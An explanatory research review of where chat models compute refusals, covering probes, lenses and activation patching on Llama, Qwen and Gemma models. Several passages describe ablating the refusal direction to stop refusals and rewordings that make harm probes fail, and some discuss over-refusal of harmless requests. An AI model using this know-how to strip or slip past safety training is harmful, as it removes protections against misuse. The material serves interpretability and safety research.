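# Where in the forward pass language models decide to refuse, and why rewording a request changes the decision

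## How a model processes a prompt and what counts as a decision to refuse

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train some language models further to answer users as an assistant would, and these are called chat models. Part of that training teaches the model to turn down some requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon, with a reply like "I can't help with that". Researchers call this behaviour refusal. It is unreliable. A model often answers a harmful request that it would refuse if the request were worded differently, and it may refuse a harmless request that sounds harmful, which researchers call over-refusal.

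Knowing where in the network a refusal comes from helps explain these failures, since a model that does not recognise harm has a different fault from one that recognises it and answers anyway. Researchers can inspect and change every intermediate number in models with public weights. To interpret what they find, they need to know the order of the network's computations and what it would mean for a network to decide something at one point in that order.

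### From a request to a row of tokens

Suppose a chat model refuses the request "How do I forge a signature?" A tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word is one token and the question mark is another, the request has seven tokens. The question mark is then the last instruction token, which is the final token of what the user wrote.

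Before the model receives those seven tokens, software wraps them in a chat template, a set of extra tokens that mark who is speaking. The model needs these because a chat model still only continues a sequence, according to *Chat templates*, a documentation page from Hugging Face, whose software many people use to run open models. Without the tokens that open the assistant's turn, the model may continue writing the user's message. Template formats vary, even between chat models built from the same base model.

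*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "post-instruction tokens" for the template tokens between the user's text and the answer. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has five of them: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a double line break. These tokens are the same for every request, but the model processes them after the whole request and before it generates any of the answer, so they are an obvious place to look for signs that it is about to refuse.

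### Layers and the residual stream

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process using a residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds its result to. Layer 3's result is still present at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. So a researcher may find a signal at a later layer than the one that produced it.

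Each layer makes two additions. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the stream at position $i$ on entry to layer $l$, and leaving out some details of scaling,

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_1^{(l)},\dots,x_i^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes both terms. The first, attention, consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes a set of weights over positions 1 to $i$ that sum to one, then adds information from those positions in proportion to the weights. The second term, the MLP or feed-forward step, works on position $i$ alone, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

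"Forge" is harmless in "How do I forge a horseshoe?", and "signature" is harmless nearly everywhere. To detect the harm in the example, the network has to combine information about the two words. Only an attention head can do that, by copying information about "forge" to the position of "signature" or to a later one.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the final position has access to the entire input, which makes it the natural place for any computation that depends on all of it. In Llama 3, that position is the double line break at the end of the template, so the model predicts the first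 word of a refusal there.

### What later tokens can and cannot do

A forward pass is one run of the network through all its layers. *Moment-KV* (2026), a paper on more efficient text generation, describes the usual arrangement, in which the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, all positions in parallel, and then processes one new token per step. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) allows for more than one pass over the prompt. Because each position uses only itself and earlier positions, splitting the prompt changes when the computation happens but not its result. The prompt pass yields the probabilities for the first answer token. If the model picks "I", that token goes through its own pass, which yields the probabilities for the second token, and so on to the end of the answer.

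Under causal masking, each position can read only itself and earlier positions. As Hugging Face's *Caching* explains, once the model has processed a token, later tokens do not change its representation. Software therefore stores what attention needs from each past token and reuses it at every step.

The two requests about forging have identical vectors at every layer up to and including the word "a", so whatever makes the model refuse one and answer the other has to begin at the sixth token. The same constraint applies to the answer. If the model's activations first register the harm forty tokens into a set of instructions, later passes can use the request and those forty tokens to change what follows, but they can't change the tokens already written.

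The location of a refusal decision therefore has three axes: layer, prompt position and generation step. In the smaller Llama 3 model, the signature request has seven instruction tokens and five post-instruction tokens. Across 32 layers, that makes 384 places in the prompt pass where a researcher could read or alter the stream, and each generated token adds 32 more. A generation step is mechanically just another position to the right, but it is treated as a separate axis because chance can affect which tokens are generated. Software often draws each answer token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs of the same prompt can have identical prompt states and still diverge at the first answer token or much later. Reasoning models add many more generation steps because they write a chain of thought before they answer.

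### How training produces refusals

Developers do not program where in a model a refusal happens. They start from a model that has learned to predict large amounts of text, and *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimisation as the usual methods for training it further.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on requests paired with example answers, which are refusals when the request is harmful. Training raises the probability of each token of the refusal, given all the tokens before it. The other two methods use comparisons in which a person or another model judges which of two answers is better. For a harmful request, the judge should prefer the refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to score answers as the judges would, then trains the chat model to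 produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation uses no scoring model and instead raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Developers differ in how they train models for safety. Among the models that Arditi and colleagues studied, the Qwen and Yi families were trained for safety through fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama families through preference optimisation. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes two more elaborate methods. DeepSeek-R1's training included reinforcement learning with a safety scorer, which had been trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B first learned to recall written safety policies and reason about them, and then received rewards from a judge model whose scoring included safety.

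All these methods grade text. They don't specify a layer or prompt position, so the network can compute the decision to refuse anywhere that leads to the right words, possibly in several places at once.

### The first answer token as a measure

Refusals from one model tend to start alike. Arditi and colleagues found that Gemma models typically open with "I cannot" and Qwen models with "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and they built a cheap measure on this. Instead of generating a full answer and reading it, they take the probabilities at the end of the prompt pass and add up those of the tokens that usually begin a refusal. If $\mathcal{R}$ is that set of tokens and $p_t$ the probability of token $t$,

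$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} p_t, \qquad \text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}.$$

The logarithm spreads out values that would otherwise crowd together near 0 and 1. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, who study models that accept spoken requests, compare two lists instead. One holds refusal openers such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", the other ($\mathcal{C}$) compliance openers such as "Sure" and "Here". With $z_t$ for the logit of token $t$, their margin is

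$$G = \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}.$$

A positive $G$ means the model leans towards refusal. Either number takes one forward pass to compute and can detect a small push towards or away from refusal, even one that leaves the written answer unchanged. That sensitivity is a large part of their appeal in experiments that alter activations.

Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested how well a response's first word indicates whether it is a refusal in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other responses. In Qwen3-8B, "I" or "As" opened 94.4% of refusals and 0.8% of other responses. But Qwen3-8B refused only 375 times in more than 29,000 responses, so that 0.8% is about 230 responses, and roughly four in ten of the Qwen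 responses that opened with "I" or "As" were not refusals. The first word also matched the refusal label partly because the researchers labelled refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot".

These measures agree less well with judgments of the whole answer. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), about 88% of a small Llama model's refusals began with "I can't", and the probability of that opening separated refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of 0.764. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one; guessing gives 0.5.) Foo and Lee found that the sign of $G$ matched the verdict on the full text for 81% of 180 answers, and for 97% where the margin was larger than 3 in either direction. Agreement fell to 70% among the answers they had produced by altering the model's activations, where margins were near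 zero. This lower agreement is a problem because such experiments tend to create borderline cases.

Judging the whole answer also has problems. The phrase list in *SafeSteer* (2026) contains "illegal" and "not recommended", so it would count instructions that come with such a warning as a refusal. The paper's alternative, a language model judge, also counts lectures on ethics or law that give no usable answer, which a list of opening phrases may well miss. Arditi and colleagues give an example of an answer that declines to write a script for an illegal break-in, then outlines the steps in the next sentence. A phrase list marks it as a refusal, while the classifier they used to detect harmful content marks it as unsafe. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) trained models to begin every refusal with a special token, but even that token made a refusal very likely rather than certain.

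Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that a chat model without a chain of thought must decide whether to refuse before its first answer token, because that token is already part of the reply. The argument is sound for the opening of the answer, but it applies to the rest only if the opening commits the model to refusing or complying, which experiments need to test.

### Four meanings of "the model decides here"

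A claim that a model decides to refuse at layer 12, or at the last token of the template, could mean any of four things, and different experiments are relevant to each.

| What "the model decides here" may mean | Experiment that tests it |
|---|---|
| An observer can predict refusal from this state | A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from activations; or a lens, which converts a mid-layer state into next-token probabilities |
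| Inserting this state causes refusal | Activation patching from a refused run into an answered run; steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations |
| Removing this state prevents refusal | Activation patching from an answered run into a refused run; directional ablation, which deletes the component of the activations along a chosen vector |
| Nothing later reverses the outcome | Resampling, which fixes everything up to this point and generates the rest many times; interventions that start later and later |

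Prediction is the weakest of the four. Foo and Lee distinguish between what a researcher can decode from a state and what the network causally uses. A successful probe shows that information can be decoded from the stream, but later layers might not use it.

Activation patching, which some papers call causal tracing, copies a vector from one run of the model into another to see whether the output changes. A researcher runs the signature request and saves the vector at some layer and position, then runs the horseshoe request with the saved vector in the same place and checks whether the model now declines to discuss horseshoes. The reverse experiment copies from the horseshoe run into the signature run and checks whether the refusal disappears. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) stresses that the two experiments test different things. The first tests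 whether the saved state is sufficient for the refusal, the second tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. If a refusal needs two components together, inserting one does nothing, but removing either stops the refusal. If either component is enough by itself, inserting one causes a refusal, but removing one does nothing because the other still produces it.

Patching also finds only what differs between the two prompts. Both forging requests are questions, so patching would miss a component that responds to questions, even if refusal depended on it. When there is no contrasting prompt, a researcher can overwrite a component with zeros, but *reward-lens* (2026) cautions that this may put the network into states it never normally reaches.

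Steering and directional ablation act on a single vector, such as the refusal direction, which tracks whether the model will refuse. Foo and Lee caution that ablation can show where refusal depends on a direction, but not where the network computes refusal. The residual stream carries signals from earlier layers to later ones, so ablation at layer 16 can remove a signal that layer 8 wrote.

For the fourth meaning, Yamaguchi and colleagues keep progressively more of a model's text, have the model write the rest ten times from each point, and score the results. Sampling like this can never completely rule out a reversal. Even if all ten continuations refuse, the reversal rate could still be as high as about a quarter, at the usual 95% confidence level. A stricter notion is the commitment point, after which even changing the model's earlier signals no longer changes whether it refuses. Researchers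 find this point by intervening later and later until the intervention has no effect.

The four can be far apart, as in this hypothetical model. When it processes "How do I forge a signature?", the residual stream at "signature" in layer 5 encodes that the request concerns paperwork. No later layer uses this information. But every paperwork request in the researcher's dataset happens to involve fraud, and the model refuses them all, so a probe on this state predicts refusal without error.

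In layer 12, at the question mark, two detectors respond to deception, and either one is enough to make the model refuse. Copying one detector's output into the run on the horseshoe prompt makes the model refuse to talk about horseshoes. If the same output is deleted from the run on the signature prompt, the model still refuses because the other detector is still active.

A third component, at layer 20 on the last template token, marks that the user wants instructions. Refusal requires both this mark and a detector, so deleting the mark removes the refusal. Patching between the two forging requests would not reveal this because both requests carry the mark.

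The model then answers, always beginning with "I can't help with that." In three runs out of ten, the next word is "However", and the model goes on to explain the forgery. In the other seven, the next word is "If", and the model offers different help and never returns to the forgery.

A probe would place the decision at layer 5, on "signature". Insertion would place it at layer 12, on the question mark, and removal would place it at layer 20, on the template's final line break. Resampling would place it at the first word of the answer's second sentence. Four research groups could each run a sound experiment, report a different one of these locations, and seem to contradict one another. A first-token measure would score all ten runs as refusals.

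## Probes and lenses: where a coming refusal can be read

Prediction is the easiest of the four meanings of "the model decides here" to test. A researcher records a model's activations while it processes a set of requests, notes which requests it refuses, and checks whether the activations predict the refusals. A probe learns from labelled examples which activation patterns go with refusal, while a lens needs no labels and converts a layer's activations into next-token probabilities.

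### Training a probe for one layer and one token

Take the residual stream at one layer and one token position and call it $h$, a vector of a few thousand numbers. The usual linear probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$s(h) = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

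Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $s$ is near 1 for requests the model refused and near 0 for requests it answered. The model's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on new requests, and trains a separate probe for each layer and position of interest.

Requests differ in length, so the sixth token of one doesn't correspond to the sixth token of another. Researchers therefore count positions from the end, and many use the last token of the whole prompt. In a chat model, that is usually a template token, which is the same for every request, so any difference between two requests at that position has arrived through attention.

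Suppose, as a toy example, that activations had only two numbers and that training gave $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$.

| Request | Model's response | $h$ | $w\cdot h+b$ | Score $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I forge a signature? | refuses | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| How do I pick my neighbour's lock? | refuses | (1, 1.4) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| How do I forge a path through snow? | answers | (1, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
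| How do I forge a horseshoe? | answers | (0, 1) | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The AUC, also called the AUROC, is 0.75 here. There are four pairs of a refused and an answered request, and the refused request scores higher in three of them. In the fourth, the lock request scores below the snow request. Accuracy also depends on a cut-off. The probe gets two of the four requests right with a cut-off of 0.5, and three with a cut-off of 0.7. The AUC is convenient for comparing layers because it needs no cut-off, but a high AUC doesn't guarantee that a cut-off chosen on one dataset will work on another.

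### How early a refusal becomes predictable

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on the last prompt token in seven chat models. Each probe was trained on 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, which a classifier labeled by whether the model's own answer was a refusal. On 500 further requests, the AUC was between 0.992 and 0.996 in every model. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same 500 requests to choose the layer. Even so, a single weighted sum, computed before the first answer token, almost perfectly ranks refused requests above answered ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe also identified 17 of the 44 refusals that a list of typical refusal openings had missed, with no false alarms among the answers it flagged.

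The best layers were fairly late, such as layer 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 24 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, but much of the information is available earlier. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes at the last prompt token to separate requests labelled for refusal from those labelled for compliance. In three models, the probes were 88 to 89% accurate at the first block and more than 99% accurate within the first half of the layers.

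High probe accuracy at the first block is weak evidence that the model has understood a request. Attention has run only once by then, so the last token can have gathered up the words of the request, but the network has had almost no chance to work out how they relate. Using harmful requests only, Howard and colleagues trained a readout to tell apart ten categories of harm, such as violence, harassment and drugs. The average AUC was already 0.903 at the first block of Qwen2.5-7B and rose only to 0.937 at block 22. When they shuffled the labels, the AUC fell to 0.497, so the readout had not simply memorised its examples. The pattern it found may still be crude, because a probe that detects "forge" and "signature" in the same request would classify most requests about forgery correctly without representing what the user wants.

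The labels are also a problem because chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. In an ordinary dataset, a probe that detects only harm will therefore predict refusal nearly as well as one that detects refusal itself. Distinguishing the two requires harmful requests that the model answers or harmless requests that it refuses, and these are rare unless a researcher looks for them.

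COAI Research (2026), in a summary of its paper *How Models Say No*, reports that probes on the 24-layer GPT-OSS-20B separated harmful from harmless content with 91% accuracy by layer 7, while the refusal consolidated only around layer 20. The organisation calls this a "knowing-acting gap". However, the two layer numbers come from different measurements, and if the harm probe succeeded at layer 7 by detecting vocabulary, the gap would look wider even though the model had not yet recognised harm.

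### Reading the stream as words

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, treats the output of an earlier layer as if it came from the last one, and puts it through the model's final normalisation step and unembedding matrix. With $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix and $\mathrm{LN}$ for the normalisation, the lens at layer $l$ gives

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h^{(l)})\big).$$

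Howard and colleagues used it to follow the word "sorry" through the 28 blocks of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They examined 17 refusals of harmful requests, all of which opened with "I'm sorry, but I". At block 18, "sorry" was not the top-ranked token in any of the 17. It first reached the top at block 22, in 14 refusals, and by block 23 it led in all 17. The word that carries the refusal, such as "cannot", was less consistent. It led in 10 of the 17 at block 22 and in 15 at the final block.

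The researchers warn against concluding from this that the model decides to refuse at block 22. Their readout locates the depth at which particular words become leading predictions, not the point where the refusal is causally decided. Their set-up supports the warning, because the lens reads "sorry" at the position where the model is about to write it, after it has already written "I'm". Following a harmful request and the word "I'm", an apology is by far the most likely continuation, so the refusal may well have been decided in an earlier forward pass. The 17 cases also include no answered requests for comparison.

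The logit lens has a technical weakness too. It assumes that middle layers store information in the form that the unembedding matrix expects, and they often don't. A token can therefore rank low at layer 12 although layer 12 contains everything needed to predict it. The tuned lens corrects for this by first passing each layer's activations through a learned translation, a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

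$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(A_l h^{(l)} + b_l)\big).$$

Training adjusts the translation until the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The logit lens is the special case in which the translation changes nothing.

Epifantsev and colleagues applied tuned lenses to the last prompt token of their questions about hazardous science. For open-ended questions, the probability of the token that usually opens a refusal rose gradually, from layer 11 to layer 25 in Llama-3.1-8B and from layer 16 to layer 35 in Qwen3-8B. It rose further for questions the model refused in most runs than for those it never refused. When the same questions came as multiple choice with an instruction to reply with one letter, the probability of the correct letter jumped within about four layers, and the probability of the refusal token stayed near zero.

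The gradual rise is an average over many questions, and averaging can turn sharp jumps at different layers into a smooth slope. Individual prompts may look more like the 17 apologies in Qwen2.5-7B. A tuned lens is also trained to predict the model's output, so it shares a weakness with probes. If the wording of a request, as represented at layer 11, correlates with refusal, the lens can learn to give "I" a higher probability based on that wording, even if the model computes the refusal later.

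A lens applied at the end of the prompt reads only the model's prediction of the next token, which in reasoning models opens a chain of thought. *First Token Matters* (2026) traced refusal openers such as "Sorry" through the layers of these models and found that they dropped in rank in the deep layers whether or not the model went on to refuse. In its example, "Okay" dominated the last three layers. A lens at this position would therefore miss eventual refusals.

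### Refusing for safety and refusing for lack of knowledge

Models also decline requests when they lack the information to answer, often in words similar to those they use to refuse harmful requests. If the two kinds of refusal share an internal signal, a refusal probe may be detecting something like a general decision to decline rather than harm.

For refusals of the second kind, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-1.7B's activations to tell them from wrong answers. The probe at layer 28 beat its baselines by the widest margin. The paper then multiplied that probe's direction by the unembedding matrix, as if it were an activation, to see which tokens scored highest. The top ten were all variants of "as", and the eleventh was "there", the second most common opening of these refusals. So this probe had mostly learned to recognise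 the first word of the coming reply. The same check can be run on any late-layer probe, and one whose top tokens are mostly refusal openings adds little to a first-token measure.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal directly. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in nearly the same words. One prompt might ask for the phone number of a person who does not exist, and another for a real person's private number. Each of these had a control that asked for something harmless that the models could answer. They kept only sets in which all six models refused the two problem prompts and answered the two controls. The models were Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a further-trained version of each.

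At each layer $l$ the researchers subtracted the activation for the control from the activation for the refused prompt and averaged over the sets,

$$d_l = \mathbb{E}_i\big[h_l(x_i^{\text{refused}}) - h_l(x_i^{\text{control}})\big],$$

once for knowledge refusals and once for safety refusals. The subtraction removes whatever the paired prompts share, including most of their wording. Between a quarter and half of the way through the network, the two resulting directions had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions and 0 unrelated ones.

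Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. A probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80 to 86% accuracy, so it had detected a pattern that both kinds of refusal share. A probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing gives 50%. The knowledge probes were 95 to 96% accurate on their own task, so they had probably detected something specific to it, such as the unfamiliarity of an invented name.

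The two kinds separated clearly only in the last layers. A logit lens showed that the shared direction there favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the two directions contrasted words about availability with words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. The evidence for a shared signal is good, but the evidence for that order is weaker. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, and the projection that shows the late split does not correct for this, which would exaggerate the split. "Commit" is also too strong a word, because none of these comparisons tests whether a later layer could still reverse the refusal.

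### Vocabulary, phrasing and the training set

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples most easily. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in Gemma, Llama and Qwen chat models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. On two harmful datasets they had not seen, accuracy was between 0 and 43%, so the worst probes labelled practically every harmful prompt harmless. A likely reason is that the harmful training examples were largely questions and the harmless ones were instructions, whereas the new datasets phrase their harmful requests mostly as instructions. Changing the layer did not solve the problem. On one of the new datasets, the probes scored 23 to 33% at the first layer, 32 to 46% in the middle and 34 to 43% at the last.

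Several controls in that study are worth copying. A simple classifier based only on word counts did almost as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, mostly scoring above 95%, so near-perfect scores on those datasets are not evidence that the probes detect anything beyond vocabulary. The researchers also had a language model replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the grammar, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these prompts as harmless. When the researchers reworded the harmless prompts to change their sentence form too, the figure rose to between 83 and 100%.

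The chat models did much better than the probes. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, they labelled at least 96% of the harmful ones correctly. The information was available to the models, but the probes had learned a poor substitute for it. If a probe gives a reworded request a lower harm score, this could therefore mean either that the model no longer recognises the harm or that the probe fails on the new phrasing.

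The remedy is to train on prompts whose words do not reveal the label. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, pairs alarming but harmless requests, such as one about killing a computer process, with harmful requests that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on seven groups of XSTest prompts and tested them on the eighth, whose alarming words were not in the training prompts. The probes' AUC was 0.88 to 0.93 across four models. The best text-only classifier reached 0.73, so the probes were using information beyond the words.

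The probes' advantage over the text classifier depends on the test set. On OR-Bench, a separately developed over-refusal benchmark, the same probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84 against 0.64 for the text classifier, and in Llama-3.1-8B the advantage nearly disappeared. At their default cut-off, the probes flagged at most 3% of everyday requests but 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful. A cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts.

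Son and colleagues' results on matched prompts suggest that vocabulary also inflates probe accuracy for actual refusals. Their probes distinguished safety refusals from near-identical controls with 82 to 86% accuracy, well below the 99% common on unmatched data. Having only 213 examples may explain some of the gap, but some of it is probably due to the loss of vocabulary cues.

### Readable but unused

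Better prompts can't show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Tsatsos trained those probes on base models, which had no chat training. When applied unchanged to the chat models built from those base models, the probes lost at most 0.006 in AUC on XSTest and usually gained a little. The information they detect was present before developers trained the models to refuse, so detecting it isn't enough to locate the decision.

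*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tests a linear probe for moral content on OLMo-3, an open model with public training checkpoints. The probe was 100% accurate at all 25 checkpoints tested, from early pretraining to the finished chat model. Removing the refusal direction from the chat model cut its refusal rate on the test requests from 25% to zero, but the model's moral judgments hardly changed. The probe still scored 100%, so its accuracy was the same before and after the refusals stopped. Swapping activations between matched requests showed that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal rather than the broader moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal drew on moral content more widely.

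In the same work, OLMo-3's activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions at the template token just before the assistant's header, compared with more than 40 at the tokens of the request. With so few dimensions, unrelated directions overlap a good deal by chance. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with a positive control, a direction known to carry moral content. Its overlap with the other moral directions was between 0.40 and 0.47, while random directions of matched variability could reach 0.56. Because the method failed to detect moral content known to be present, a low overlap at this token is not evidence that such content is absent. The comparison has to use the request's own tokens, or two directions that both come from the template token.

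Inspecting a probe's weights does not solve the problem either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in a Gemma chat model, using a dictionary learned by a second network to split the activations into separate features. The features that the probe weighted most overlapped by only about 12% with those that the model's output depended on. Deleting features in both groups flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Deleting an equal number that only the probe weighted flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. The probe-only features mainly changed the probe's own score.

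Researchers can control for this last problem by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output, with random changes of the same size for comparison. Foo and Lee did this with harmful spoken requests on one of their speech models, Qwen2.5-Omni. Deleting the refusal direction at layer 16 of the language model moved the margin between refusal and compliance openers about 7 points towards compliance. Deleting a 16-dimensional subspace in the projector, which passes the audio on to the language model, moved the margin by only 0.14. Random directions moved it by at most 0.02 at every site, so the large effect at layer 16 did not come from just disturbing the activations.

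## Activation patching: which layers and prompt tokens can cause a refusal

Activation patching can test whether a model's internal state causes a refusal by putting that state into a run where it would not otherwise occur. A probe can't test this because it reads the state without changing it.

### A patching experiment, step by step

The experiment requires two prompts that differ in harm and in as little else as possible. The requests about forging a signature and forging a horseshoe would work if "signature" and "horseshoe" have the same number of tokens. If "signature" were one token and "horseshoe" two, every later token would shift by one position, and a patch meant for the question mark would be applied to the wrong token. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding the components behind a behaviour, says the prompts must match in form, length and tokenization. Otherwise, the difference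 between their activations reflects incidental differences in wording as well as the feature of interest.

The researcher caches all the residual-stream vectors from the signature run, 384 of them in the smaller Llama 3 model, and patches them into the horseshoe run one at a time. For example, when the computation reaches layer 14 at the question mark, the researcher replaces the vector there with the cached one and lets the pass continue. Higher layers at the question mark then use the altered vector, as does every later position that attends to it. The researcher records how the output changed and repeats the procedure for the other 383 vectors, producing a map of the effects by layer and token.

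Parts of the map are predictable in advance. Patches on tokens up to and including "a" change nothing, because both runs have the same vectors there. Patching "horseshoe" in the first layers amounts to replacing the word with "signature", so it will cause a refusal in any model that refuses the signature request. Patching the last template token after the final layer copies the vector from which the model computes its first answer token, so that token's probabilities will match those of the harmful run. The informative results come from the layers and tokens between these extremes.

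To compare places and prompt pairs, researchers often divide the change by the gap between the two unaltered runs. With $m$ for any measure of refusal, such as the margin $G$ between refusal and compliance openers, the normalised effect is

$$E = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}{m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}}}.$$

Suppose that $G$ is −4 for the horseshoe request and +6 for the signature request, a gap of 10. Patches into the horseshoe run might then give these invented results:

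| Place of the patch | $G$ after the patch | $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| "a", any layer | −4 | 0 |
| Question mark, layer 14 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Last template token, layer 14 | −2 | 0.2 |
| Last template token, after the final layer | +6 | 1 |

The patch at the question mark moves the margin halfway, which is enough to make the model lean towards refusal. But if another pair had margins of −8 and +2, an effect of 0.5 would leave the margin at −3, and the model would still answer. A study that reports normalised effects can therefore rank places differently from one that counts refusals. Normalised effects are also unreliable when a pair's two margins are close, because dividing by their small difference amplifies noise.

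The reverse experiment copies activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, and its effect is $(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{patched}})$ divided by the same gap. A high value means the refusal depended on the activations that the patch overwrote.

### Attribution patching, a fast approximation

Each place on the map requires a forward pass. That is manageable for 384 vectors, but each layer of the smaller Llama 3 model has 32 attention heads, and patching each head at each position would take more than 12,000 passes for a single pair of prompts. There are even more connections between components. *Beyond Patching* estimates that GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, has around 10,000, before counting token positions.

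Attribution patching replaces these passes with an estimate. If $a$ is an activation in the harmless run and $a'$ the cached one from the harmful run, then

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a m(a).$$

The gradient $\nabla_a m(a)$ gives the rate at which the refusal measure changes with each number in the activation. One backward pass computes the gradients for every place at once. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, could therefore score all their candidates with two forward passes and one backward pass.

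The estimate assumes that the measure keeps changing at its initial rate from $a$ to $a'$, which can be badly wrong. For example, suppose $m(x) = x - x^2$ for a single number $x$, and a patch moves $x$ from 0 to 2. The slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated effect is +2, but the true effect is −2. An error like this would make a component that suppresses refusal appear to promote it. A common fix, which *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) applies to refusal, is to average the gradient over several points between the two activations. Here the slope falls steadily from 1 to −3, so its average is −1 and the estimate becomes the correct −2. This requires a few more passes, but far fewer than patching every activation.

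A more accurate gradient estimate can't correct for a bad outcome measure. Yeo and colleagues found that attribution patching on its own often selected irrelevant features, which they explained by its dependence on a single answer token. They got better results by limiting the search to features that pointed roughly along the refusal direction. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, used attribution patching only to shortlist attention heads, then ran full activation patching on those heads.

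### Early experiments on Llama-2

In 2023, researchers used patching on Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta model with 32 layers, and found that a refusal can start from a token that has no content of its own. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests, all of the form "Tell me how to make a" followed by an object such as a gun or a pie. They measured the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure" at the end of the prompt. As expected, patching had strong effects at the object in early layers and at the last token in late layers. It also had a strong effect in layers 5 to 15 at an opening square bracket, which is part of the template's marker for the end of the user's turn and is the same for every request.

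Patching the bracket at layer 9 made the model refuse a request about pie, though it still understood that the request was about pie. The refusals gave reasons related to pie, such as the risk that a recipe might promote unhealthy eating. A patch can cause a refusal simply by transferring the word "gun", but this one apparently transferred something closer to "this is harmful" without changing the topic.

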